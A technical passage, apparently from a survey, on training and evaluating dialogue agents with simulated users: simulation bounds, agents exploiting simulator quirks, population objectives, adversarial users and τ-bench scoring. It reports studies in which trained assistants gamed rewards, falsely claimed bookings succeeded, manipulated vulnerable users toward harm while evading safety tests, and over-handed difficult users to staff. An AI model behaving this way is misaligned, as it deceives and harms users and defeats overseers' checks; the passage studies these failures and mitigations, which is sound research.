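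This problem is likely to grow during training. At first, an assistant gains the most reward by correcting real mistakes, such as booking the wrong day. As those mistakes become rare, a larger share of the differences in reward comes from quirks of the simulator.

### How far simulated and real results can diverge

The last section's limit for rewards that depend only on the final result has a short proof. Let the final reward lie between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a correct booking. The *total variation distance* between people's reactions and the simulator's is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of reactions. If 40% of people object to a reply and 10% of simulated users do, the distance is at least 0.3. Suppose the distance is at most *e* at every turn.

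Start with conversations in which people write all H user turns, so the expected reward is J. Now let the simulator write the last user turn. Everything before that turn stays the same, and a change of *e* in the distribution of one turn can move the average of a number between 0 and 1 by at most *e*. Next, let the simulator write the last two turns, then the last three, and so on. After H steps the simulator writes everything, and the expected reward is Ĵ. Therefore

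|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ He

With e = 0.05 and 10 turns, the two success rates can differ by up to 0.5, so an assistant that appears to succeed 90% of the time might really succeed only 40% of the time.

Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that adding up the errors overstates the gap, because it can count more than the entire probability. They track the overlap instead. If people and the simulator share at least 1 − e of their probability at each turn, they share at least (1 − e)^H of it over the whole conversation. Applied to a final reward, this gives

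|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H

which is 0.40 in the example. The gap can really be that large. Suppose real customers have a 5% chance of giving up at each turn, simulated customers never give up, and every conversation that reaches the end succeeds. The assistant then succeeds with all of the simulated customers and 60% of the real ones.

The error per turn has to stay below about half a percentage point to guarantee a gap of at most 5 points over 10 turns. Current simulators can have much larger errors. In Huang's study, the GPT-6 Luna simulator objected too often when the assistant endorsed an opinion, with an error of about 19 points or more. An error of that size at each of five turns would allow a gap of 65 points. This is a worst case, since many differences in how users react don't affect whether the task succeeds, but training favors the differences that raise the reward.

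The error in these formulas must be measured on conversations with the new assistant, not on the old assistant's logs. In the argument above, people write the turns before each replacement, so the histories are people's conversations with the new assistant. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) splits the gap in the same way. If we replace the turns from the beginning instead of the end, the histories are the simulator's conversations with the new assistant, as in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023).

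A simulator's error can be much larger with the new assistant than on the logs. Suppose the error is 0.5 when the assistant asks three questions at once and 0.005 otherwise, and the old assistant asked three at once in 1% of its turns. The average error on the logs is about 0.01, which seems to limit the gap between simulation and reality to 0.1 over 10 turns. If the new assistant learns to ask three questions every time, the error is 0.5 at every turn, and the limit rises to almost 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a limit that depends on both the model's error on the recorded data and the distance between the new policy and the policy that produced the data.

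A developer can measure the first few errors by having people talk to a partly trained assistant, or by having them take over simulated conversations halfway through. The developer can compare how often people and simulated users object, answer or leave, since comparing whole distributions of text isn't practical. The difference in each rate is a lower bound on *e*.

### Policies that fit their own simulator

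In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) tested how well a policy works with a simulated user it wasn't trained on. They fitted the bigram model, Levin's model and Pietquin's model to the same recorded travel bookings, then trained a separate flight-booking policy on each. In the test, a policy earned 25 points for each of four slots filled and another 25 for each slot confirmed, and lost one point per system action.

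The policy trained on the bigram caller averaged 129.9 points with that caller. The best of the four hand-written systems in the recordings averaged 108.2 with real callers, so the learned policy seemed 20% better. With Pietquin's caller, the learned policy averaged only 62.9.

The bigram policy had learned to mention a detail in passing, as in "a flight to Boston", and wait for the caller to react. The recordings contained replies to turns that included such a mention, so the bigram caller also replied when the mention was all the system said. Pietquin's caller seldom replied to a mention alone, especially if the detail was correct, so the policy spent several turns trying to confirm the same details and lost points for length. The bigram caller was also useless for comparing policies, because all three scored about the same with it. A poor simulator can therefore make the policy trained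 on it look good in two ways, because the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's flaws and tests on the simulator can fail to show that other policies are better.

Switching simulators didn't expose every fault, because it can't detect an error that all the simulators share. All three policies opened by asking for all four details at once, and on average they requested more than 90% of the missing details in a single turn, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. None of the simulated callers had trouble with several questions at once, but real callers might hang up, and a speech recognizer would probably make more mistakes with their longer answers.

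Schatzmann and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the system's actions in 643 of the recorded dialogues matched each learned policy, then checked whether closer matches earned more points. The correlation was 0.28 for the policy trained on Pietquin's caller, 0.21 for Levin's and 0.16 for the bigram policy. They treat 0.16 as not significant, but their threshold is suited to about 100 dialogues, not 643. The ranking is more informative, and the bigram policy comes last, as it did in the test with Pietquin's caller. The method takes little work and needs no simulator, but it is of little use for judging behavior that no recorded system showed, such as opening with four questions.

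Neural simulators have produced similar results. In *ConvLab-3*, which presents a toolkit for building dialogue systems, Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) trained policies on three simulated users and tested each policy on all three. One of the simulated users, ABUS, is agenda-based. The other two, TUS and GenTUS, are neural networks trained on recorded dialogues, and GenTUS writes sentences as well as dialogue acts. The table gives the success rates.

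| Simulator used for training | Tested on ABUS | Tested on TUS | Tested on GenTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABUS | 93% | 71% | 56% |
| TUS | 87% | 79% | 59% |
| GenTUS | 89% | 86% | 63% |

GenTUS is harder than the other simulators for every policy, so the fair comparison is between policies in the same column. The policy trained on GenTUS leads in two columns and is 4 points behind in the other. It beats the TUS policy on TUS, so training on a simulator doesn't always produce the best policy for that simulator. A developer who compared only each policy's score with its own simulator would reject the GenTUS policy, with 63%, and choose the ABUS policy, with 93%. No people took part in this test, so it shows which policy performs best with unfamiliar simulators, but not which one people would find most useful.

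### A predictable language model

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in an agent that uses tools. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They set the customer's temperature to 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other, which made the customer much more predictable in the first run.

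The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned higher rewards in training, and earned them sooner. Zeng and colleagues tested both agents on τ²-bench at different points in training. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the scores of the agent trained with the low-temperature customer stayed high throughout. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with a customer at a temperature of 1.0 held steady or improved in the GPT-4.1 tests and eventually overtook the other agent.

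The reward in *LOGIGEN* depends on whether the database ends up in the right state, so the agent couldn't earn it with flattery or a false claim of success. This check doesn't prevent the agent from exploiting the simulator, because the simulated customer's replies still affect how easy the task is. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned wording that drew extra hints or favorable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. Their curves fit this explanation, but the paper includes no examples of such wording. The agent may instead have forgotten how to handle customers it no longer met. The evidence is also limited to one comparison between two runs, and the tests didn't involve people.

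A gap between simulated and real scores that widens as training continues points to exploitation. A high simulated score alone does not, because simulated customers can be easier to serve than real ones from the start. Phan and colleagues tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with different customers on τ-bench, without training it on any of them. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading language models as customers, a gap of about 20 points.

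In the same results, the three general language models agreed with each other to within 2 points, but all missed the human result by about 20. A developer who trained an agent on one and tested it on the other two could mistake their agreement for accuracy. The simulators trained specifically to act as users were off by at most 10.3 points, so a test that includes one of them is more informative than a test with three general models.

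### Weaknesses that people share

In the examples so far, the policy exploits a quirk of the simulator, so it fails with people and a human trial will expose it. But a simulated user can also accurately reproduce a human weakness. If people like to hear that their plans are good, an assistant can earn high ratings from both real and simulated users by approving bad plans. The human ratings will then match the simulated ones, even though the assistant harms the real users who rate it highly.

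Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with *gameable* users, who can be led by harmful means to give positive feedback. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, in four settings. Language models played the users and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the assistant learned |
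|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting the user's urge to gamble, steal or use drugs, for example | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed, which the user couldn't see | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Getting an undecided user to try something harmful, such as smoking, which the user then enjoyed | To leave out the dangers |
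| Politics | Agreeing with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training method was an iterated version of *Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO), which learns from individual replies marked good or bad and doesn't need two replies to the same message. In each round, the assistant talked to the simulated users and was then trained on the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the method found new behavior only by random sampling. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned the harmful behavior.

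All the users in these runs were gameable. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy setting with a mix of gameable users and users who gave high ratings only to responsible advice. The assistant could see a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as easily convinced or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

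The small percentage offers little protection because the assistant can treat the two groups differently. Encouraging the gameable users raises its reward with them without lowering its reward with the others, so the highest-scoring policy is the same whether gameable users make up 2% or 50% of the total. A smaller share only means fewer examples to learn from, and selecting extreme ratings can partly make up for that. If the gameable 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply nearly a third of the thumbs-up conversations.

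The assistant could learn whom to target even when the profile didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both groups, it learned the pattern faster when the only clue was the user's favorite color. When both groups started with identical messages and the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others, who would never have rewarded that behavior.

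Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for toxic language and for telling users what they want to hear, so the model looked safer than it was. The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant learned instead to question whether the trip was a good idea, which the filter was less likely to catch. Because such a filter helps determine what the assistant is trained on, the assistant can learn to exploit its blind spots, just as it can with the simulated user's.

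One objection is that the feedback was unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, users who tried something harmful enjoyed it, and the prompts told the raters for gameable users how to behave. A real traveler who reached the airport without a ticket would not give a thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how common it is. They argue that this requires only a small minority of real users who sometimes reward harmful answers. Users might do so because they enjoy having their views confirmed, rate the answer before the harm appears, or cannot see what the assistant did, as in the booking example. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators.

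This reply is convincing, though limited. The traveler will be angry at the airport, but users usually give their rating at the end of the chat. The experiment can't show how many of a company's users are gameable, or whether their messages would identify them as clearly as these profiles did. But it does rule out the assumption that a few such users can be ignored because everyone else gives sound feedback.

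### Warning signs and responses

Each of the signs in the table can also have a harmless cause, so each needs a check.

| Warning sign | Possible harmless cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while success with another simulator falls | Chance, if the test is small | Repeat the test with the same user goals and more conversations |
| One phrase appears in more and more replies | It is a useful question | Paraphrase the replies before the simulator reads them, and see if success drops |
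| Conversations become unusually short or long, or pile up at the turn limit | The assistant has become more efficient or more thorough | Compare with the lengths of conversations with people |
| Replies contain more and more questions or facts | The tasks need them | Have a few people answer the same replies |
| One kind of action crowds out the rest | The old policy used it too little | Read conversations in which it earned a high reward |

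Zhu and colleagues built the last two measures into ConvLab-3. They note that too much information overwhelms people but not simulated users. Counting the acts in each turn would have flagged the 2005 policies that opened with four questions.

Reading transcripts can reveal tricks that nobody thought to count. It is best to start with the highest-scoring conversations, since they will include any successful trick. A random sample is also useful if it is large enough to include small groups of users. If an assistant misbehaves with only 2% of users, 200 random conversations will contain about four examples. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy showed no difference at that percentage, so a developer has to test the assistant on the kinds of users it met in training. A judge model can help detect open encouragement of harm, but it may miss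 subtle steering. Checking the assistant's written reasoning can't replace these tests, because in those experiments the reasoning almost always described the harmful advice as good for the user.

When an assistant exploits the quirks of a single simulator, the simplest response is *early stopping*. The developer saves a copy of the assistant every 50 steps or so, tests each copy with a held-out simulator built on a different model, and keeps the best one. In the LOGIGEN experiment, this would have meant keeping the low-temperature agent from around step 600 or 700, before its retail score with GPT-4.1 fell. A single small dip may be due to chance and is no reason to stop. The final score should come from a third simulator or from people, because choosing the best of 20 copies favors those that the held-out simulator overrates, just as choosing among 1,000 versions did.

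A developer can also keep the trained model close to the original by penalizing replies the original would have been unlikely to give. This limits how far conversations can move from those on which the simulator was checked, but it also limits real improvement. Zeng and colleagues set the weight of this penalty to zero in their main training runs. Virtual Taobao, a simulator of online shoppers, uses a related constraint. Training on several simulators at once makes it harder for the model to exploit the quirks of any one of them.

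None of these responses removes errors that all the simulators share, so a trial with people is still necessary. The most revealing trial compares an early copy of the assistant with a late one. If the late copy earns much more reward in simulation but does no better with people, the extra training has mostly fitted the assistant to the simulator. The trial also has to measure more than ratings, or it will miss weaknesses that people share with the simulators. For the airline's assistant, researchers could check whether the booking exists and ask customers again after the flight.

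## Training and testing with a varied population of simulated users

Real customers differ, and an assistant that suits most of them may fail the rest. A developer who trains or tests an assistant with varied simulated users has to decide which differences to simulate and how much weight to give each kind of customer.

### Differences that change behavior

A difference between simulated users is useful if it changes what the assistant has to do.

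| What varies | Two airline customers | What the assistant has to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One moves a flight, the other cancels one passenger out of three | Handle simple and complicated requests |
| Patience | One leaves after two unsuitable offers, the other considers ten | Make a good offer early |
| Knowledge | One knows the fare rules, the other thinks every ticket is refundable | Explain the rules when necessary |
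| Disclosure | One states the €60 limit at once, the other only when asked | Ask the right questions |
| Language | One writes full sentences, the other writes "sunday instead??" | Interpret unclear messages |
| Correction | One points out a wrong date, the other doesn't notice it | Confirm details before booking |
| Underlying model | One is played by a GPT model, the other by a fine-tuned simulator | Avoid relying on one model's habits |

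Giving simulated users different names and occupations may not make them behave differently. If one prompt describes Ana, a nurse, and another describes Tom, an accountant, little in the prompts suggests that they would react differently to an €85 fee. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) compared the personality questionnaire answers of 100 simulated people per method with those of 1,000 real people. Simulated people defined only by a name covered 28.1% of the human distribution, versus 51.5% for profiles based on US demographic statistics and 62.9% for profiles from a program optimized for variety. Questionnaire answers don't show how varied these simulated people would be as customers, but in a written scenario, the less varied personas stayed polite even after a distracted driver had badly damaged their car.

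Demographic details can even distract from behavior. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) suggests that a model may write shallower profiles of people when given their true demographics. Varying a behavioral trait is more informative. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) used such a test and found that a car assistant served simulated users worse if they revealed their preferences only when asked.

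A simulated user's trait also shouldn't have the same effect in every situation. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites findings from psychology that most variation in trait-related behavior occurs within a person, not between people. For example, a customer may be relaxed about their seat but furious about a missed connection.

### Three ways to score a population

Suppose there are several types of user. Let p_k be the share of type *k* and J_k(π) the expected return of policy π with that type. The usual objective is the average return over the population:

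J_avg(π) = Σ p_k J_k(π)

The worst-case objective counts only the type that the policy serves worst:

J_min(π) = min_k J_k(π)

Between these two is the average over the worst-served fraction α of users, which in finance is called conditional value at risk:

J_α(π) = min_q Σ q_k J_k(π), where 0 ≤ q_k ≤ p_k/α and Σ q_k = 1

The minimum puts as much weight as possible on the types with the lowest returns, but no type k can get more than p_k/α. When α = 1, the result is the ordinary average return. When α is no larger than the share of the worst-served type, the result is that type's return.

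In an invented example, three types of customers make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the total. Policy A's success rates for the three types are 90%, 90% and 30%, and policy B's are 75%, 75% and 70%.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 87% | 75% |
| Worst-served 20% | 75% | 74% |
| Worst-served 10% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Worst case | 30% | 70% |

A is better on average, but B is far better for the third type. B also does better when the objective covers only the worst-served customers, if they make up less than about 18% of the total. The developer has to take this fraction over customer types, not single conversations. A fails in 13% of conversations and B in 25%, so the worst 10% of conversations are all failures under both policies and don't show which policy is better.

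The worst case depends heavily on which types of user are on the list, but not on their shares. If one simulated customer wants something impossible, every policy has a worst-case score of zero. Chance also has a large effect on the measured worst case. If an assistant succeeds in 80% of conversations with each of 20 types of user, and the developer runs 50 conversations per type, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 69%.

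### Training on several simulators

More variety can make training worse. In *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) trained several neural networks, each starting from different random weights, to imitate one rule-based simulator. They called the set the Diverse User Model Ensemble (DUME). When they trained a dialogue policy on whole conversations with the ensemble, its success rate fell from 86.5% to 72.8%. Because the networks all imitated the same simulator, many of the differences between them were probably errors, which build up over a conversation.

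Using the ensemble for fewer turns worked better. Tang and colleagues had the policy hold a full conversation with the rule-based simulator, then went back to a random point in it and let a member of the ensemble continue for at most five turns. With about one such turn for every five ordinary ones, the success rate rose to 93.2%. Two other learning algorithms improved by 6.6 and 10.8 points. But all the tests used the same rule-based simulator as the training, so they don't show that the policies became better with unfamiliar users.

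Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, did test this. Their method, MUST, trains one policy on four simulators, three of them from the experiment by Shi and colleagues and one based on GPT. The simplest version chooses among them with equal probability. An adaptive version measures the policy's success rate x_j with each simulator from time to time, and then chooses simulator *j* with a probability proportional to

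1 / (x_j + b_j − τ min x)

Here min x is the lowest success rate, and τ controls how strongly the method favors difficult simulators. With τ = 0.5 and b_j = 0, success rates of 95%, 80% and 60% would give selection probabilities of about 22%, 29% and 49%. The term b_j = √(2 ln t / T_j), where *t* is the training step and T_j is the number of times the method has chosen simulator *j*, is meant to encourage exploration. In the published formula it discourages exploration, because it is larger for rarely chosen simulators and makes them even less likely to be chosen. This effect shrinks as training continues, and no simulator's probability falls to zero.

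| Simulators used for training | Success with three unfamiliar simulators | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| The best single one | 92.3% | 84% |
| Four, with equal probability | 93.4% | 92% |
| Four, adaptive | 94.7% | 92% |

Each policy had only 50 conversations with people, so the 8-point lead of training on a mix of simulators over training on the best single one could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that mixing protects against choosing a bad simulator, since policies trained on just one of the other three succeeded with people only 34% to 76% of the time. Choosing simulators adaptively made training faster, but the resulting policy did no better with people than the one trained by choosing them with equal probability.

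A mixture of two simulators can also be closer to real behavior than either simulator alone. Mehri and colleagues chose one of two simulators at random for each conversation and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users. On coding tasks, a mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had a divergence of 0.226, compared with about 0.25 for each alone. This works only if the two simulators have different faults. In theory, an equal mixture's divergence is never higher than the average of the two simulators' divergences, but it can be higher than that of the better simulator. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to gemma-4-31B-it, which behaves similarly, raised the divergence from gemma's 0.297 to 0.346. Mehri and colleagues didn't train an assistant on any of these mixtures.

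Adding randomness to one simulator is an easier way to get variety. In the LOGIGEN experiment, an agent trained with a higher-temperature simulated customer eventually did better with an unfamiliar one. But a higher temperature is unlikely to make a cooperative customer withhold information throughout the conversation.

### Users who are hard to help

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built four kinds of difficult user:

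- users who ask for things the agent can't do
- users who digress, and complain if the agent ignores the digression
- users who lose their temper when the agent fails or takes too long
- users who send very short or unfinished messages

The program starts with an ordinary simulated user and makes additional calls to a language model to change the user's goal or messages. A tracker records which details have reached the agent. If a message breaks off before the date, for example, the tracker marks the date as unsent and the user supplies it later. Each failure or delay by the agent makes the user more likely to become angry. The program reruns any conversation in which the user never conveys everything the agent needs.

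On MultiWOZ tasks, digressions lowered Qwen3-235B's success rate from 77.8% to 57.3%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 92.7% to 89.3%. With angry users, the agents apologized far more often, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed for each task.

Shim and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter agent. After training only on conversations with cooperative users, it succeeded with 91.6% of such users but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Training on equal amounts of all four difficult behaviors raised the second figure to 85.7% and the average over all five kinds of user from 78.8% to 86.9%. Success with cooperative users did not fall. However, the test users were all simulated and were of the same kinds as the training users.

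*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* uses real conversations to find out which difficulties to simulate. Its method, Persona Policies, has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates personas. Each version gets a score based on 19 features of the users' messages, such as their length and how often they push back. One part of the score is a detector's estimate of how human the simulated users look. The other part is coverage:

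coverage = 1 − (d₁ + d₂) / 2D

Here d₁ is the average distance from a real user to the nearest simulated one, d₂ is the average distance from a simulated user to the nearest real one, and D is the average distance between real users. Negative values count as zero. d₁ is large when the personas are realistic but all alike, and d₂ is large when they include wild exaggerations.

The search produced personas such as a distracted commuter and a skeptic worried about privacy. A search that started with only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users ended with about the same coverage, which suggests that the difficult behavior came from the human data rather than the starting point.

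To test whether the personas were useful for training, the researchers fine-tuned one agent on successful conversations with the default simulator and another on the same amount of data that included conversations with the new personas. With four difficult simulators that neither agent had trained on, the second agent's success rate was 17% higher in relative terms on retail tasks, and 8% higher on airline and retail tasks combined. In 239 chats between the agents and 36 people, the second agent succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the first. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, or the 23% relative improvement reported in the paper's summary, and its standard error is about 6 points if each agent had half the chats.

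The share of chats with unwanted actions also fell, from 18.6% to 10.2%, while the average chat grew from 13.5 to 15.2 turns. Participants saw cards with a language model's suggestions for what to do next, so their behavior wasn't entirely their own. The result is promising, but a larger study with people pursuing their own goals would be more convincing.

### Adversarial users with an honest goal

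A developer can also search for the user who gives a particular agent the most trouble. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, present a method for this called StressSim. It keeps the user's goal fixed and varies the written tactics, such as when to reveal a detail. A language model reads the resulting conversations and rewrites the most successful tactics, using 20 conversations per task. Each conversation gets the score

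−(share of subtasks completed) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0)

A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0 and an invalid one between −6 and −5, so the search cannot raise the score by making a task impossible.

Judge models decide whether each conversation is valid, and the final results include only valid ones. The user must state or confirm every detail the agent needs, move the conversation forward and genuinely pursue the goal. The user's messages must also be natural, consistent and not too repetitive. An airline customer who mentions the €60 limit only after hearing a price can pass, but one who never gives the new date fails.

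On retail tasks from τ-bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 58.8% of attempts with the standard user and 38.4% with the adversarial one, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 48.0% and 33.2%. The paper's headline reductions of 69% and 62% are in the chance that four attempts at the same task all succeed. The most common tactic was to hold back a detail or a later request until a certain point in the conversation. The search didn't always find the hardest user. On MultiWOZ, users who asked for unavailable services caused more failures than the ones it found.

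Two people checked 100 conversations using the same rules as the judge. Their agreement with the judge on overall validity, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.68 and 0.84, and their agreement with each other was 0.84. Disagreement with the judge was greatest on whether the user had given all the necessary details, where the judge tended to be too strict. Impossible tasks therefore probably caused few of the failures.

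The check shows that these users are fair, but few real customers would behave exactly like them, because each one uses tactics chosen to defeat one agent on one task. The success rate with them is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't predict how often the agent will fail in service.

The tactics also transferred poorly. Those developed against GPT-5.4-nano lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate to 45.6%, but had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer would therefore need to repeat the search for each new version of an agent. Sharma and colleagues used the adversarial users only for testing, so it is unknown whether training on them improves an agent's performance with people.

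### The costs of variety

Strong persona descriptions can produce simulated users who resemble no real person. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) describes a test of whether people disclose more when a website links to its privacy policy. Simulated users with personas focused on security and privacy gave false information in at least 99 of 100 cases, with or without the link. With personas written for the situation, the number of such cases fell from 100 without the link to 21 with it, close to the published effect. As with directive amplification, a strong label can outweigh the situation. Such users are also useless for training because they react the same way to every reply.

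Difficult users can also make an assistant too cautious. In the experiments by Shim and colleagues, agents handed difficult users over to human staff so often that the researchers removed the eight τ-bench tasks in which a handover was the right answer. Overrepresenting a rare type of customer in training has a similar effect. Suppose a confirmation question lowers the reward by one point for every customer, and only the third type benefits from it. At that type's real share of 5%, the question raises the average reward only if the benefit is more than 20 points. If training raises the share to 25%, the benefit only has to be more than 4 points.

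An assistant that recognizes a customer's type can avoid much of this conflict. If it could use policy A with the first two types and policy B with the third, it would succeed 89% of the time on average and 70% of the time with the third type. This works only if customers reveal their type early enough. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the assistants used the same ability to tell users apart to single out gameable users.

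The share of real users who belong to each type is usually unknown. Shim and colleagues suggest equal weights as a reasonable default, with more weight for any type that needs special attention. Paglieri and colleagues argue for covering the full range of people first, since a developer can resample the population later to match known shares, but someone still has to measure those shares. Logs can help, although they leave out people who never tried the assistant.

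A developer can still calculate whether the uncertainty affects the choice of policy. Policy A has the higher average as long as the third type makes up less than 27% of customers, but policy B is better for the worst-served 10% once that type exceeds 2.7%. A developer who knows only that the share is between 2% and 15% can conclude that A has the higher average, but needs a better estimate to tell which policy is better for the worst-served 10%.

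## Testing tool-using agents with simulated customers

A developer choosing between policies such as A and B needs their success rates. For agents that look up and change a company's records, these rates often come from τ-bench or a test modeled on it.

### One task in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one shop task, the simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save.

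The agent can't see these instructions. It has a document with the shop's rules, and tools that read or change the shop's database. One rule allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and ends the conversation by writing a stop marker. A program then calculates the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would produce, and 0 otherwise. Here the only correct change is the return of the bottle. The second factor is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions the second amount gets 0.

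This scoring works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each task, looked for ambiguities in the customer's instructions, and revised the instructions until they found none. An agent can also break some rules and still earn a reward of 1, for example by processing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation.

The customer model runs at a temperature of 1, so repeated runs of a task produce different conversations. If *c* out of *n* runs succeed, the estimated chance that *k* runs would all succeed is

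pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 75%, but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 21%. In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61% on the shop tasks and a pass^8 below 25%.

### Customers who also have tools

Simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk, but people who call technical support also have to operate their device. For phone support, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer 30 tools for reading and changing the settings of a simulated phone. A program builds each task from small faults. For example, it switches on airplane mode, the customer has to switch it off, and the program then checks whether the phone has a connection. The faults can be combined into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark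 uses 114.

If the agent asks what the status bar shows, the customer can look it up with a tool instead of making up an answer. In another test, agents controlled the phone themselves, with no customer involved. Their success rates were about 20 points higher than when they had to guide a customer, so communication accounted for much of the difficulty.

### When the customer makes the mistake

If the simulated Davis doesn't ask about the exchange, a good agent has no reason to mention 41.64, so it fails the task. Several groups have counted such errors. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, calls errors such as invented identity details or contradictory demands critical if they can make even a correct agent fail. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, compared two models in the customer's role, with GLM-5.2 as the agent.

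| Test | Conversations with any customer error | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop tasks | 40% | 12% |
| τ²-bench, phone support | 16% | 6% |
| *τ-Knowledge* | not given | 2% |
| *J-tau*, GLM-5.2 as customer | 63% | 24% |
| *J-tau*, Qwen3.5-397B as customer | 78% | 50% |

The first two rows come from Barres and colleagues. Comparisons between benchmarks are rough because two people with customer-service expertise labeled the errors in *τ-Knowledge*, while a judge model labeled those in *J-tau*. But the last two rows use the same judge and agent, and the rate of critical errors was twice as high with one customer model as with the other.

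If the simulated customer makes a critical error in 12% of runs, a flawless agent might score only 88%. If the errors occur independently in each run, the agent's pass^4 would be 0.88⁴, or about 60%. Differences between the scores of two very good agents may then come mainly from how often the simulated customer made critical errors.

A narrower role leaves less room for error. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a manual review found only 4 wrong replies among 312 from a simulated user that answers an agent's questions. The share of conversations with a wrong reply would be higher, since a conversation can include several replies.

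An agent's success rate reflects some simulated-customer errors much more than others. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept a GPT-5.5 agent fixed and changed only the simulated customer, which moved the average reward from 0.644 to 0.796. When the customer strayed from its goal, the agent's success rate was 52 points lower on average. The most common fault, revealing information too early, was associated with a drop of only 4 points. Giving the customer tools doesn't rule out invented actions either. In one successful phone-support conversation, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool to do it.

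Checking why conversations failed can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a language model identified the main cause of each failure on τ²-bench, and a researcher checked samples of its labels. With people as customers, the agent's success rate was 61%, or 75% after removing failures caused by the customer or the test software. With UserLM as the customer, it was 22% before this correction and 70% after it. The uncorrected 22% is a poor measure of the agent because UserLM caused three quarters of the failures.

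### The same tasks with 451 people

An audit can find a simulated customer's mistakes, but it cannot show whether a customer that makes none behaves like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tests this by comparing 31 language models with 451 paid participants living in the United States. The participants held three conversations for each of the 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

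The researchers' User-Sim Index combines six comparisons with people. Four of them concern behavior:

- communication style, such as message length and politeness
- information, meaning how much detail the customer gives and how early
- clarification, which covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty
- reaction to errors, such as frustration, accusations or a change of plan

Each is an average over several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its *Dice score* is

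100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. GPT-4o wrote three words or fewer in 1.0% of its messages, compared with 29.0% for people, which gives a score of about 7.

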